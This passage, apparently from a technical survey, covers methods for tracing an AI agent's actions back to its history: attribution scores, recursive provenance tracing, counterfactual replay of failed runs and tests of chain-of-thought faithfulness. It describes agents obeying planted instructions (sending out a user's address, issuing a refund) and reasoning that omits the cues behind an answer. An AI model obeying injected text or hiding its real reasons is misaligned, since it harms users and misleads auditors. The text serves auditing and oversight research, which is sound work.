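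The researchers then tried to change the agent's moves by altering its hidden states. A probe on the hidden states near the end of the reasoning predicted fairly well how settled the decision was, but pushing those states in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the states of up to 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best. Replacing the reasoning text with text from another decision was much more effective. The model then gave that decision's move an average probability of 60% to 67%, and its original move 13% to 17%.

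The model may have used the information even though the edits failed, since other edits or edits at other layers might have worked. But the failures show why finding account 5521 in an agent's hidden states would not establish that this information determined the payment. An investigator would still need to change it, in the text or inside the model, and see whether the payment went to a different account.

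## Tracing an action back through a long history

An agent may read a tool result, restate the useful part in a note, copy it into a tool call and then summarise all this for the user. A method that scores the whole history in one pass tends to attribute the agent's action to the latest copy of the information. Tang and colleagues, at Brown University and Microsoft, call this provenance collapse.

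In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that their travel insurance will cover a full refund. The claim depends on the customer's health reason for cancelling (turn 23) and on an insurance field in a booking record (turn 9). The agent had combined the two at turn 24. A single pass gave its highest score to turn 27, a tool result that confirmed the cancellation and contained nothing about insurance.

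Models also make less use of distant text, so the researchers separated the effect of distance from that of the number of links in the chain. Among sources within four turns of the claim, average attention found 65% of those one link away but only 30% of those two or three links away. On a second set of conversations, the figures were 59% and 21%. Average attention therefore missed more sources when restatements came between them and the claim, even when the sources were close by. Distance also lowered the rates, which fell to 32% in the first set and 19% in the second for sources one link away but at least ten turns back.

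### Revealing the history step by step

Qian and colleagues replay the history in order. They show the model the first item, then the first two, and so on, and each time compute the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took:

ψᵢ = log p(a | h₁, …, hᵢ)

The temporal gain of an item is the change when it appears:

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

Here is the calculation for the payment to Alice, with invented values:

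| Item revealed | ψ | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's standing instruction (h₁) | −25.0 | – |
| User's request to pay Alice $400 (h₂) | −9.5 | 15.5 |
| Call to the lookup tool (h₃) | −9.4 | 0.1 |
| Lookup result, account 5521 (h₄) | −0.6 | 8.8 |
| Agent's note repeating the number (h₅) | −0.1 | 0.5 |

After the request, the model would still have to guess a four-digit account number, so ψ is close to log(1/10,000), or −9.2. The lookup result supplies the number and raises ψ by 8.8. The note adds little because the number is already in the history. Leave-one-out on the finished history could give the lookup result a score near zero, since the note would still contain the number.

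Most of these shortened histories are also situations that the agent was really in, so the method largely avoids the broken histories that deletion creates. (The exception here is the history ending at h₃, a tool call with no reply.)

Unlike a Shapley value, temporal gain uses only the order in which things happened, which matters when pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose an agent reads refund policy A and then policy B. A gets all the credit if either policy is enough for the refund, and B gets it all if the agent needs both. A rule that the agent reads early and needs later can therefore score nothing. The formula also gives no gain to the first item, which is usually the system message.

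In a second stage, Qian and colleagues score each sentence s within the items that had large gains:

Drop(s) = log p(a | h₁, …, hᵢ) − log p(a | h₁, …, hᵢ without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | h₁, …, hᵢ)

A large drop means that the action depended on the sentence, and a high hold means that the sentence is nearly enough by itself. The final score is their sum, in which the term for the full text cancels:

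Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | h₁, …, hᵢ without s)

The score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything else up to that point. Because the text stops at item i, later restatements can't hide the effect of removing the sentence.

The evidence comes from eight runs that the researchers constructed themselves. In one, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The item with the largest gain was an earlier message about an expensive laptop, and the top-ranked sentence in that message said the laptop had helped the user earn $800. In another, an email contained a planted instruction to send out the user's address, and the method picked out the email and then the instruction.

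Five annotators marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five chose counted as correct. Drop and hold ranked a correct sentence first in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite, the random-deletion method. These percentages correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, so the whole difference may come from two cases. The annotators worked only within items that the first stage had selected, so this comparison didn't test temporal gain.

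Liu and colleagues, at the University of Illinois and IBM, tested temporal gain on 1,041 questions with annotated sources, using three small open models. It ranked the right source first in 26% of cases with one model, 7% with another and 0.1% with the third. Leave-one-out ranked the right source first in 32% to 45% of cases. With the third model, temporal gain still put the right source in the top three 42% of the time, but something else must have ranked first in almost every case. The table for Alice suggests one possible reason. The user's request has the largest gain there, but someone asking about the account number needs the lookup result.

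### Following restatements back to their source

Tokengeist, the system built by Tang and colleagues, breaks the search into short steps:

1. Score all the text before the target with an existing method, such as average attention, and keep the three highest-scoring turns.
2. If a turn came from the user or the system message, stop there.
3. If a turn is a tool result, move to the call that produced it and make that call the new target. The log already records this link.
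4. If the agent wrote the turn, make the whole turn the new target and return to step 1.
5. After at most eight links, discard any link that scores below 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* had earlier used a similar idea within a single response, tracing influence back to the prompt through the text the model generated in between.

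For the payment to Alice, the trace might run from the transfer back to the agent's note, the lookup result, the lookup call and then the user's request, which supplied the name. The trace ends at the user's request even though the account number came from the bank's record. Someone checking for a planted account number would therefore have to examine the intermediate steps as well as the request.

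Tang and colleagues tested Tokengeist on 3,970 pieces of text from 685 conversations with tool-using agents. The longest chain had 17 links. One measure was source recall, the share of the original sources that a method finds. With average attention as the scoring method, a single pass found 11–38% of the sources and Tokengeist found 82–94%, across four small open models and two sets of conversations.

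Some of this increase was inevitable because a single pass could return at most three turns, while Tokengeist built graphs of about 18 turns on the longer conversations. But the main measure, edge F1, also penalises wrong links, and it rose from 18.8 to 52.5 out of 100 on those conversations. About a third of that gain came from the fixed link between tool results and tool calls, which barely affected source recall.

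The scoring method affected how accurately Tokengeist traced the route more than whether it reached the sources. When Tang and colleagues used a scorer that compared only the wording of sentences, Tokengeist still found 77% of the sources in the longer conversations, but its edge F1 was 14.7.

Models wrote most of the reference answers. GPT-5.4 chose the pieces of text to explain, and then it and three newer OpenAI models each drew a graph of the sources. The researchers generally kept a graph if at least two models agreed on which turns belonged in it. One researcher settled 52 difficult cases, mostly by choosing among the models' graphs. Three researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and accepted 95. The instructions to the models included Tokengeist's own rule that a tool result depends only on the call that produced it. The scores therefore measure agreement with how OpenAI's models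 read a transcript under these rules.

Recursive tracing can also show where a mistake began. In one conversation, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancelled the flight anyway. The correct trace leads to the outdated request, because the agent acted on it. On mistakes like this, Tokengeist raised the F1 score for finding the source of the error from 0.16 to 0.66. It was no better than a single pass at finding the text the agent should have followed (0.28 against 0.30). An auditor may need to compare the action directly with the rules to find an instruction the agent ignored.

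### Making the auditor's question an input

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels more than 1,300 agent runs, including some in which the agent refused an unsafe request. Some unsafe actions also have a chain of contributing steps, but the paper assigns each run exactly one primary cause, partly because annotators would find it harder to agree on a set of causes.

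The primary cause of an action can depend on what the auditor wants to know. For the payment to Alice, it could be the user's request or the lookup result. Liu and colleagues therefore give their system the auditor's question along with the history and the action. Their benchmark has 1,396 questions about the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, how an earlier failure led to an action, and the source of unsafe behaviour.

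For policy questions, the system chooses among individual clauses of the system message, because an auditor would learn very little if it named the whole message. In one run, a shop's agent asked a customer to confirm a new address before changing it. The system correctly picked the clause that requires confirmation before any database update. Given the same run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead picked a general statement of what the agent can help with.

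The system ranks the possible sources with small open proxy models. Each proxy chooses between the real action and an alternative that lacks whatever the auditor asked about. Call the proxy's preference for the real action J. The rest of the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of J with respect to each token's embedding, and add up the absolute values to get the token's sensitivity, aᵢ.
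2. Multiply aᵢ by exp(Rᵢ/τ). Rᵢ is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the question's main words, and a smaller τ gives this similarity more influence.
3. Add up the results for the n tokens in each unit and divide by √n, which reduces the advantage of long units.

Two of the three proxies used τ = 0.1. At this setting, a token with a similarity of 0.3 gets about seven times the weight of an equally sensitive token with a similarity of 0.1. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with an average of 41 forward passes for leave-one-out.

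If all three proxies rank the same unit first, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a four-billion-parameter model chooses from the proxies' top-three lists. The system found the right source for 64.5% of the test questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the four commercial models Liu and colleagues tested. The confidence intervals overlap (61–68% and 57–64%), and stronger commercial models are now available.

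The results varied greatly by type of question:

| Type of question | Example | Proxy system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | Which rule governed this address change? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Parameter provenance | Where did this account number come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Failure propagation | Why did the agent repeat the lookup? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | What led the agent to send out private data? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

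The proxy system did worst at finding where values came from, mostly because it picked later mentions of the same information. This is a serious weakness for security work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted text. Agreement among the proxies didn't help, since they often made the same mistake. Accuracy on these questions rose to 45.1% when Liu and colleagues ignored agreement and always let the larger model choose, and it reached 51.5% with top-five lists. Recursive tracing targets the same weakness, but Liu and colleagues did not combine the two methods.

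To check whether the system responds to the question, they also changed the question while keeping the history and action fixed. They measured the mean reciprocal rank of the original source, which is 1 if the source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. It fell from 0.67 with the original question to 0.51 with a vague one and 0.36 with a question about something else.

GPT-5.6 drafted the benchmark's reference answers, and people checked them. For 17.6% of the questions, at least one reviewer thought another source was also plausible, so even a perfect method might not match all the reference answers.

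### Matching outputs to inputs by similarity

All the methods so far, except the version of Tokengeist that compares wording, require running a language model over the history. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Lenovo that avoids this by using much smaller embedding models, which turn words and sentences into vectors. The system runs beside the agent.

For each sentence the agent writes, LMLineage searches every input document for the passage whose words best match it. The score for a passage w is

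score(w) = (average over words in the sentence of the best cosine similarity with any word in w) × √(length of w)

As written, this formula always favours a longer passage, so the search presumably limits the length. Passages are typically about as long as the sentence itself. LMLineage then compares the sentence with the best passage from each document and selects the most similar one. It uses the similarity as its confidence in that source and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. For example, it might attribute a sentence 72% to the user and 28% to the model. The 28% is only one minus the similarity, so it doesn't measure how much the model relied on its training.

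Hou and colleagues labelled 71 sentences from ten Chinese web-search cases with help from a language model. They then had three other models answer the same questions and scored the attributions against the original labels. LMLineage identified the type of source (the user, the web or the model's own knowledge) with 66% to 79% accuracy. In replays of longer conversations, accuracy fell to between 55% and 63%.

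Comparing each output with every input sentence was slower and less accurate, at 41% to 57%. A web page could contain thousands of sentences and the user's question only two or three, so a web sentence often matched best by chance. Choosing one passage per document first reduces this bias.

The confidence figures are unreliable for identifying the source, differing from actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average. They were better at separating input text from the model's own knowledge, where the gap was about 18 points.

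The researchers also used the links to find documents that an agent had stopped using, so that software could shorten them. In ten artificial conversations that changed topic halfway through, LMLineage detected the change in three and never marked the wrong document. In the other seven, it had mistakenly attributed text from the old document to the user's question.

LMLineage took about a second per turn on a graphics processor in the replays, and it could help an auditor choose which passage to read first. But similarity does not reliably distinguish exact values, because an embedding model may represent a sentence about account 5521 almost the same way as one about account 3310.

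### Attribution scores and reading the trace

An auditor can also have a model read the whole log and check it for particular faults. Chaduvula and colleagues compared this with attribution scores. GPT-5 read the logs of an airline service agent on 50 tasks, without access to the outcomes, and marked each run for six kinds of fault. It found that the agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this fault and 73.5% of runs without it. (These percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper reports 28 and 22.)

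For the attribution side of the comparison, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the six marks and used SHAP to explain its predictions. The most influential marks were for departing from the user's intent, losing track of the state and using tools incorrectly. SHAP received only these marks, not the text of the runs, so the comparison provides little evidence about methods such as Tokengeist.

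GPT-5's marks don't establish causes. Runs with incorrect tool use succeeded more often than runs without it (70% versus 57%), perhaps because the agent was attempting more complicated operations. The marks could still work well with text-level attribution. For example, GPT-5 might flag a wrong booking date, and Tokengeist could then look for its source. Testing whether a particular step made the run fail requires running the agent again.

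### Textual links, causes and proxies

Suppose the agent's memory contained account 5521 before the lookup returned it. Temporal gain would probably credit the memory, because it came first. LMLineage would credit whichever passage had the closer wording. A human annotator might choose the lookup, since the agent had just called it. Each of these links between two pieces of text is real, but none shows which copy the model used. To test this, an investigator could change the lookup result to 7730, leave the memory alone and see which account the agent pays.

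Many of the textual links in the reference graphs seem to involve text that affects the output, at least for the small models that did the scoring. When Tang and colleagues ran Tokengeist with ContextCite, which measures how hiding text affects the output, the edge F1 on the shorter conversations was 65.8, close to the 70.3 for average attention.

Those models had usually not written the conversations, so their scores might not apply to the model that acted. Liu and colleagues tested this on runs by Qwen3.5-9B, an open model they could also use to explain its own actions. When the models were given the same histories, two from IBM's Granite family chose Qwen's original actions much less often than Qwen itself did. Yet both ranked the annotated sources higher than Qwen did. Liu and colleagues conclude that a proxy doesn't need to behave like the acting model to be useful.

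This is true if the goal is to find the source an annotator would choose. But if a model that would have acted differently finds that source more reliably than the acting model does, the test mainly measures how well a proxy reads the log and provides little evidence about what influenced the acting model. Chlenski and colleagues compared different models' sentence scores more directly and found that they agreed only partly, which suggests that proxies capture only part of that influence.

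Even with the acting model's weights, an auditor may also need its original system prompt. Tang and colleagues could reproduce a model's original attention almost exactly from a finished transcript when they included that prompt. Without it, the three highest-scoring turns matched in only one of 36 cases. Outside auditors often can't see the system prompt. They can use a proxy to find the step where a ZIP code first appeared, but to learn whether GPT-4.1 relied on that step, they would have to change the ZIP code there and rerun GPT-4.1.

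## Experiments that re-run the agent from an earlier step

In counterfactual replay, researchers restore a run to an earlier step, change one thing and let the agent continue. They have used it mostly on failed runs, where reading the transcript has proved unreliable for finding the step that caused the failure.

### Finding the decisive step by reading

Failure attribution means identifying the step or agent that caused a run to fail. Much of the research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes it as containing 184 failed runs by two systems of cooperating GPT-4o agents, with the decisive step labeled in each run. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. This definition implies an experiment in which a step is corrected and the agents are re-run from there,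 but the models tested on the benchmark only read transcripts.

The best methods in the original paper found the labelled step in 25.5% of the shorter runs and 8.8% of the longer ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52% of the shorter runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the longer ones (11 of 28).

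*Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, doesn't need annotators to guess. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step, inserts an error and lets the run continue. It keeps the result only if the run now fails, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark to train an attribution model. This produced 12,326 failures with 18 kinds of error. The labels have a much better causal basis than an annotator's opinion, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the agents' own. An agent that succeeded once may also fail by chance on a second attempt, so one failed continuation doesn't prove that the inserted error caused the failure.

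### Always naming the last step

A method can score well on some sets of failures without reading the runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, collected failed runs by airline and retail service agents. In three of their sets, a rule that always picks the last step as the point of failure was right for 67%, 88% and 96% of the failures.

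Most of these agents failed by giving up, either stopping early or handing the customer to a human, when they could still have completed the task. No single step had ruined such a run, so the convention was to label the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. One model judge agreed with the labels in 41% of cases in the 88% set, and in 85% after Naagarajan and Streif told it about the convention.

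They also used replay to search for the really decisive step in each failure, defined as the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the correct final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step, and on these the last-step rule did little better than chance.

The shortcut works only on benchmarks with many such failures. On the longer Who&When runs, the last-step rule is right only 12% of the time, compared with 28% for the best published method. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule based on position alone, which would make scores from different benchmarks easier to compare.

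### Disagreement among experts

Even careful readers often disagree about which steps caused a run to fail. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56% were marked by only one expert and 16% by all three. Some disagreements came from different ideas of the right strategy. For example, if an agent writes code to answer a question, one expert may consider that a mistake because they would have searched the web first, while another may think it was a reasonable start.

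In and colleagues therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them, and score a model by how closely its ranking matches this one. On runs by a hand-built system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. They are probably right about the scoring, but three experts can agree on a step that made no difference to the outcome.

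### Reading hidden states instead

Zheng and colleagues tested whether small open models represent the failing step internally even when they give the wrong answer. They trained linear probes on labelled Who&When runs to score each step from the model's hidden state. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the shorter runs, the highest-scoring step was correct 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the best prompt.

They then tried to get the model to use this information with a method they call grafting. It finds attention heads that tend to focus on the failing step, takes a vote among them and steers the heads that write the answer towards the step with the most votes. Qwen's accuracy rose to 30%. Unlike prompting, however, both methods learned from labelled runs in the same benchmark, so the probes may partly have learned where annotators tend to put their labels.

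Naagarajan and Streif had more success using hidden states to detect that a run had failed. They averaged the hidden states from successful runs and scored each new run by how far its furthest step was from this average. A failed run scored higher than a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 64% when they scored runs by length. But that furthest step was the labelled one in only 12% of retail failures. False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, an alarm that goes off for 10% of the successful runs would catch about 32 failures and raise 95 false alarms.

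### Redrawing one decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each depends on earlier ones. The agent's action at step k depends on the history so far and on chance, and the tool's result depends on that action. The outcome, a score from 0 to 1, depends on the whole run.

An intervention changes one variable and lets everything after it follow. Shah's software can force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model. Its basic operation is simply to redraw an action:

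1. Keep all the recorded steps before step k.
2. Have the same model choose its action at step k again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare how often the bad outcome occurs with what happened in the original run.

Suppose a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund, and the agent obeys. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

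| Step redrawn | Runs that still end in the refund |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 42% |
| 2. Decide to give a refund | 40% |
| 3. Issue the refund | 98% |
| 4. Write a confirmation | 100% |

Looking up the order at step 1 was harmless, but redrawing that step has a large effect because the agent then also makes the decision at step 2 again. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, here step 2, and calls it the point of commitment.

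This rule names one step even if two were jointly responsible. For such cases, Shah calculates Shapley values, where v(S) is the probability of the bad outcome when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the others. In one test, the outcome is bad only if two independent steps both go wrong, each with probability 0.3. Then v is 0.09 if the agent redraws both, 0.3 if it redraws one and 1 if it redraws neither. Each step's Shapley value is

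½(0.3 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.3) = 0.455

and the two add up to the total effect of 0.91. Redrawing steps one at a time would give 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.7 for the later one, which counts much of the effect twice. Shah's software estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45, and almost zero for an irrelevant third step.

Shah validated the method only on small synthetic models like this one, where the right answer is known. Redrawing also misses mistakes that an agent makes every time. If the agent misreads a refund policy on every attempt, no step will seem to matter. Finding that mistake requires forcing a different action or changing the policy text.

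### Measuring the chance of success at every step

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied replay to real coding agents. It defines the value of a history, V(hₜ), as the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from step t with its remaining step budget. In a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero. The drop at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

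They estimated V for 47 failed runs by an agent using the open model Qwen3.6-27B, all on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and settled on the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before that step and in none of 32 from just after. Someone reading the transcript could easily overlook this step because the search itself was harmless.

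Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, read the same transcripts and marked the first mistake in each. In 66% of cases, the estimated chance of success did not fall at the marked step. Only 7 of 162 marked steps coincided with the largest drop in that estimate, and 43 came after the run was almost certain to fail. The two GPT-6 models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

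These results don't show that the models were wrong about what counts as a mistake. If the agent usually makes an error, V already reflects that error before it happens, so it causes little further drop. Small drops are also hard to detect because many of the comparisons used 16 continuations on each side of the step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually. In simulations based on the measured values, even the full procedure identified the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

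V is more useful for deciding when to start again. Shen and colleagues restarted 30 of the failed runs at the point where a fresh attempt seemed to have a clearly better chance than continuing. The fresh attempts succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% for continuing. They calculated that restarting wherever a model had marked a mistake would lower the overall success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because it would interrupt runs that were going well.

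### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests diagnoses by applying them. The agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. The tasks contain traps such as outdated policies and customers with the same name. A program checks the final records exactly, so no model has to judge the result.

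A second model, the diagnoser, reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step by re-executing the recorded actions and checking that every tool result matches the original. It carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent continue, five times. It also does this with the agent's own action at the same step, as a placebo. The score is

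causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The placebo matters because agents often recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis re-ran agents from randomly chosen steps without changing anything, 28% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis would have received credit for these successes.

The experiment included only failures that the agent tended to repeat. A failure qualified if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded in at most one of five continuations from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

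In one of them, the agent's email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 diagnosers supplied a correct email at step 43. All five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo, which gives a causal repair of +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, but three of five placebo runs did, for a score of −60. Scores for single failures are rough because there are only five continuations of each kind.

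Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest average, at +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because some runs contained several independent mistakes.

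When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol always choose the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. Agreement with other models was not a good guide to performance. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but came eighth in causal repair.

A successful repair doesn't have to address the original cause. If an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the payment may work. But a manager who wants to prevent future wrong refunds needs to know about step 5.

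### Diagnosing a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they unfolded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and could replace the action, but only once per run. It didn't know whether the run would fail. The test used the same 62 failures and 25 successful runs.

| Model | Causal repair after the failure | Causal repair while supervising | Interventions in 25 successful runs |
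|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | +43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the better diagnosers but the weakest supervisor. The 14.5-point difference between its diagnosing and supervising scores was statistically significant, unlike the differences for the other three models that did both jobs. Sol could have made most of its later diagnoses while supervising, since 90% of them concerned irreversible actions. But as a supervisor it tended to step in early and have the agent read a document or an order, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. Sol did this in 81% of its interventions on failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the others.

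One of the four models showed a gap between diagnosis and prevention. That is weak evidence of a general gap, but it is enough to show that a company shouldn't choose a supervisor by how well it explains past failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, did about as well as the best supervisor. This is encouraging because supervision requires a model call before every irreversible action.

False alarms would matter more in deployment than they did here. About 70% of the test runs were heading for failure, and the supervisors intervened in nearly all of those. If only 1% of runs fail, a supervisor that also intervenes in 8% of successful runs would interrupt about eight successful runs for every failing one. These interruptions did almost no harm in the simulated shop, but replacing a correct payment in a real bank could do harm.

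### Changing only what the agent remembers

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose that anyone who attributes an agent's action to something in its history should support the claim by changing the history and re-running the agent, or by using a method that such experiments have validated.

Statistics from finished runs can mislead. In one collection of tests, 84.9% of successful attacks on agents arrived through responses from online services. That figure mostly reflects how the researchers designed the tests, since 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified delivered the attack that way. It therefore doesn't show that agents are too trusting of these responses.

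Their preferred experiment freezes the outside world and the agent's software at one step and changes only the text that the agent reads. They distinguish four kinds of change:

- **Healed history:** correct the errors in the history and see whether the agent now succeeds.
- **Provenance swap:** keep the words the same but attribute them to someone else, such as the user instead of the agent. In one experiment they cite, models corrected wrong claims much more often when the claims no longer appeared as their own thoughts, by 23 to 93 percentage points.
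- **Placebo history:** substitute harmless text of the same length, to check whether length alone causes the problem.
- **Counterfactual injection:** insert an error, an outdated value or a summary that was not there before.

Re-running an agent after editing its history measures only the effect of the edited text. If an investigator changes Alice's account number to 7730 in the history but leaves 5521 in the bank's database, the agent may look up the number again and discover the conflict. The investigator must change both the history and the database to learn what would have happened if the database had contained 7730 all along.

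### Checking that the restored run is the same run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want researchers to publish a replay certificate, a measurement of how closely restored runs match the original when nothing is changed. They found no earlier agent study that reported one.

Their own test shows why a simple check isn't enough. They ran a fixed program in place of a language model, in an environment where tools fail at random. At 24 points, they saved a snapshot, restored it and compared the continuation with the live run. The snapshots were identical byte for byte, and each restored process started with the same random seed as the live one. Five restored copies always agreed with each other, but differed from the live run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

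The snapshots had not saved the position in the random number sequence. If the live run had already used 40 numbers, it continued with the 41st, while every restored copy started again from the first. Comparing restored copies with each other could not have revealed the problem, because they all started from the same position. Saving the position removed all the differences.

The final results were the same in every case, because the program retried each failed call until it worked. The test therefore doesn't show that earlier replay studies reached wrong conclusions. A language model might react to a failed call by trying something different, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

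### Replay outside a test environment

Replay takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, including about 55 to test the models' labels. Canale and Soulis's method takes ten continuations to check one proposed repair, but someone must first propose the repair. An investigator could use replay for a serious incident, but not for each of the bank's 10,000 daily requests.

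Side effects are a harder obstacle, because every continuation of the payment to Alice might send another $400. The bank would need a copy of its systems in which payments are not real. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason. Replaying recorded tool results only partly solves the problem, because the recording has no result for a call the agent didn't make in the original run. In one small trial by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of 56 repeated model calls had already departed from the original path.

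Even a good copy may not reproduce every run. Shen and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers without network access, and still had to discard about a quarter of the runs because some output, such as a random value, differed. The remaining runs may be simpler than those an investigator most wants to explain.

Closed models add another source of variation. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of four comparable responses matched the original, while a model on their own servers reproduced all 34 responses. Investigators can compare success rates over many runs instead of expecting exact repetition, but they have fewer options if the provider has updated or withdrawn the model since the incident.

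An experiment can also replay a single decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that returns to one decision point, edits the text the agent had there and looks at what the agent does next, because full runs take more computation and may diverge for unrelated reasons. For the payment to Alice, the bank could change the lookup result to 7730, ask the model for its next action 20 times and discard each transfer before it reaches the payment system. This would show whether the agent copies the number from the lookup result, but not whether it would have noticed the mistake later and corrected it.

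## The agent's own account of its reasons

Asking an agent why it did something takes a single call, whereas replaying a failed run can take hundreds of continuations. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, so the log may already contain an explanation. These accounts are easy to read, but they can be wrong about what produced the action.

### Reasoning before the action, explanation after it

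An agent that reasons first writes reasoning r after reading the history H, then chooses an action a. If an auditor later asks a question q, the agent writes an explanation e. With ~ meaning "drawn from", the order is:

r ~ p(r | H)

a ~ p(a | H, r)

e ~ p(e | H, r, a, q)

An agent's reasoning, or chain of thought, comes before the action and can affect it. In the grid experiment, for example, replacing an agent's reasoning with text from another decision usually changed its move. An explanation the agent gives after acting can't have affected the action. If the agent says it paid account 5521 because the lookup returned that number, it may just be reading its own log, and another model given the same log might write the same sentence.

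*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, says such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also notes that asking a model to explain its answers can make the answers worse. An agent that has to justify each decision may therefore decide differently from one that doesn't.

Reasoning written before an action can also be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this can happen, each of which needs its own test:

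| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes reasons to fit it | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe that computation | Alter or remove some of the reasoning, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and check whether performance falls |

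### Adding a cue

The cue test is the most common of these. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a note in the file saying "the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to B.
4. Count how often its reasoning mentions the cue.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports results for two early reasoning models. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

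These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how strong the cue was. Suppose a model answers B 20% of the time without the cue and 80% with it. A quarter of the B answers would have occurred anyway, so a perfectly faithful model might mention the cue in only 75% of them. If the cue raises the rate only from 20% to 25%, that figure falls to 20%. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that faithfulness tests should allow for this kind of random variation, and some newer tests do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leaves out cue results if fewer than 10% of the questions show a detectable effect.

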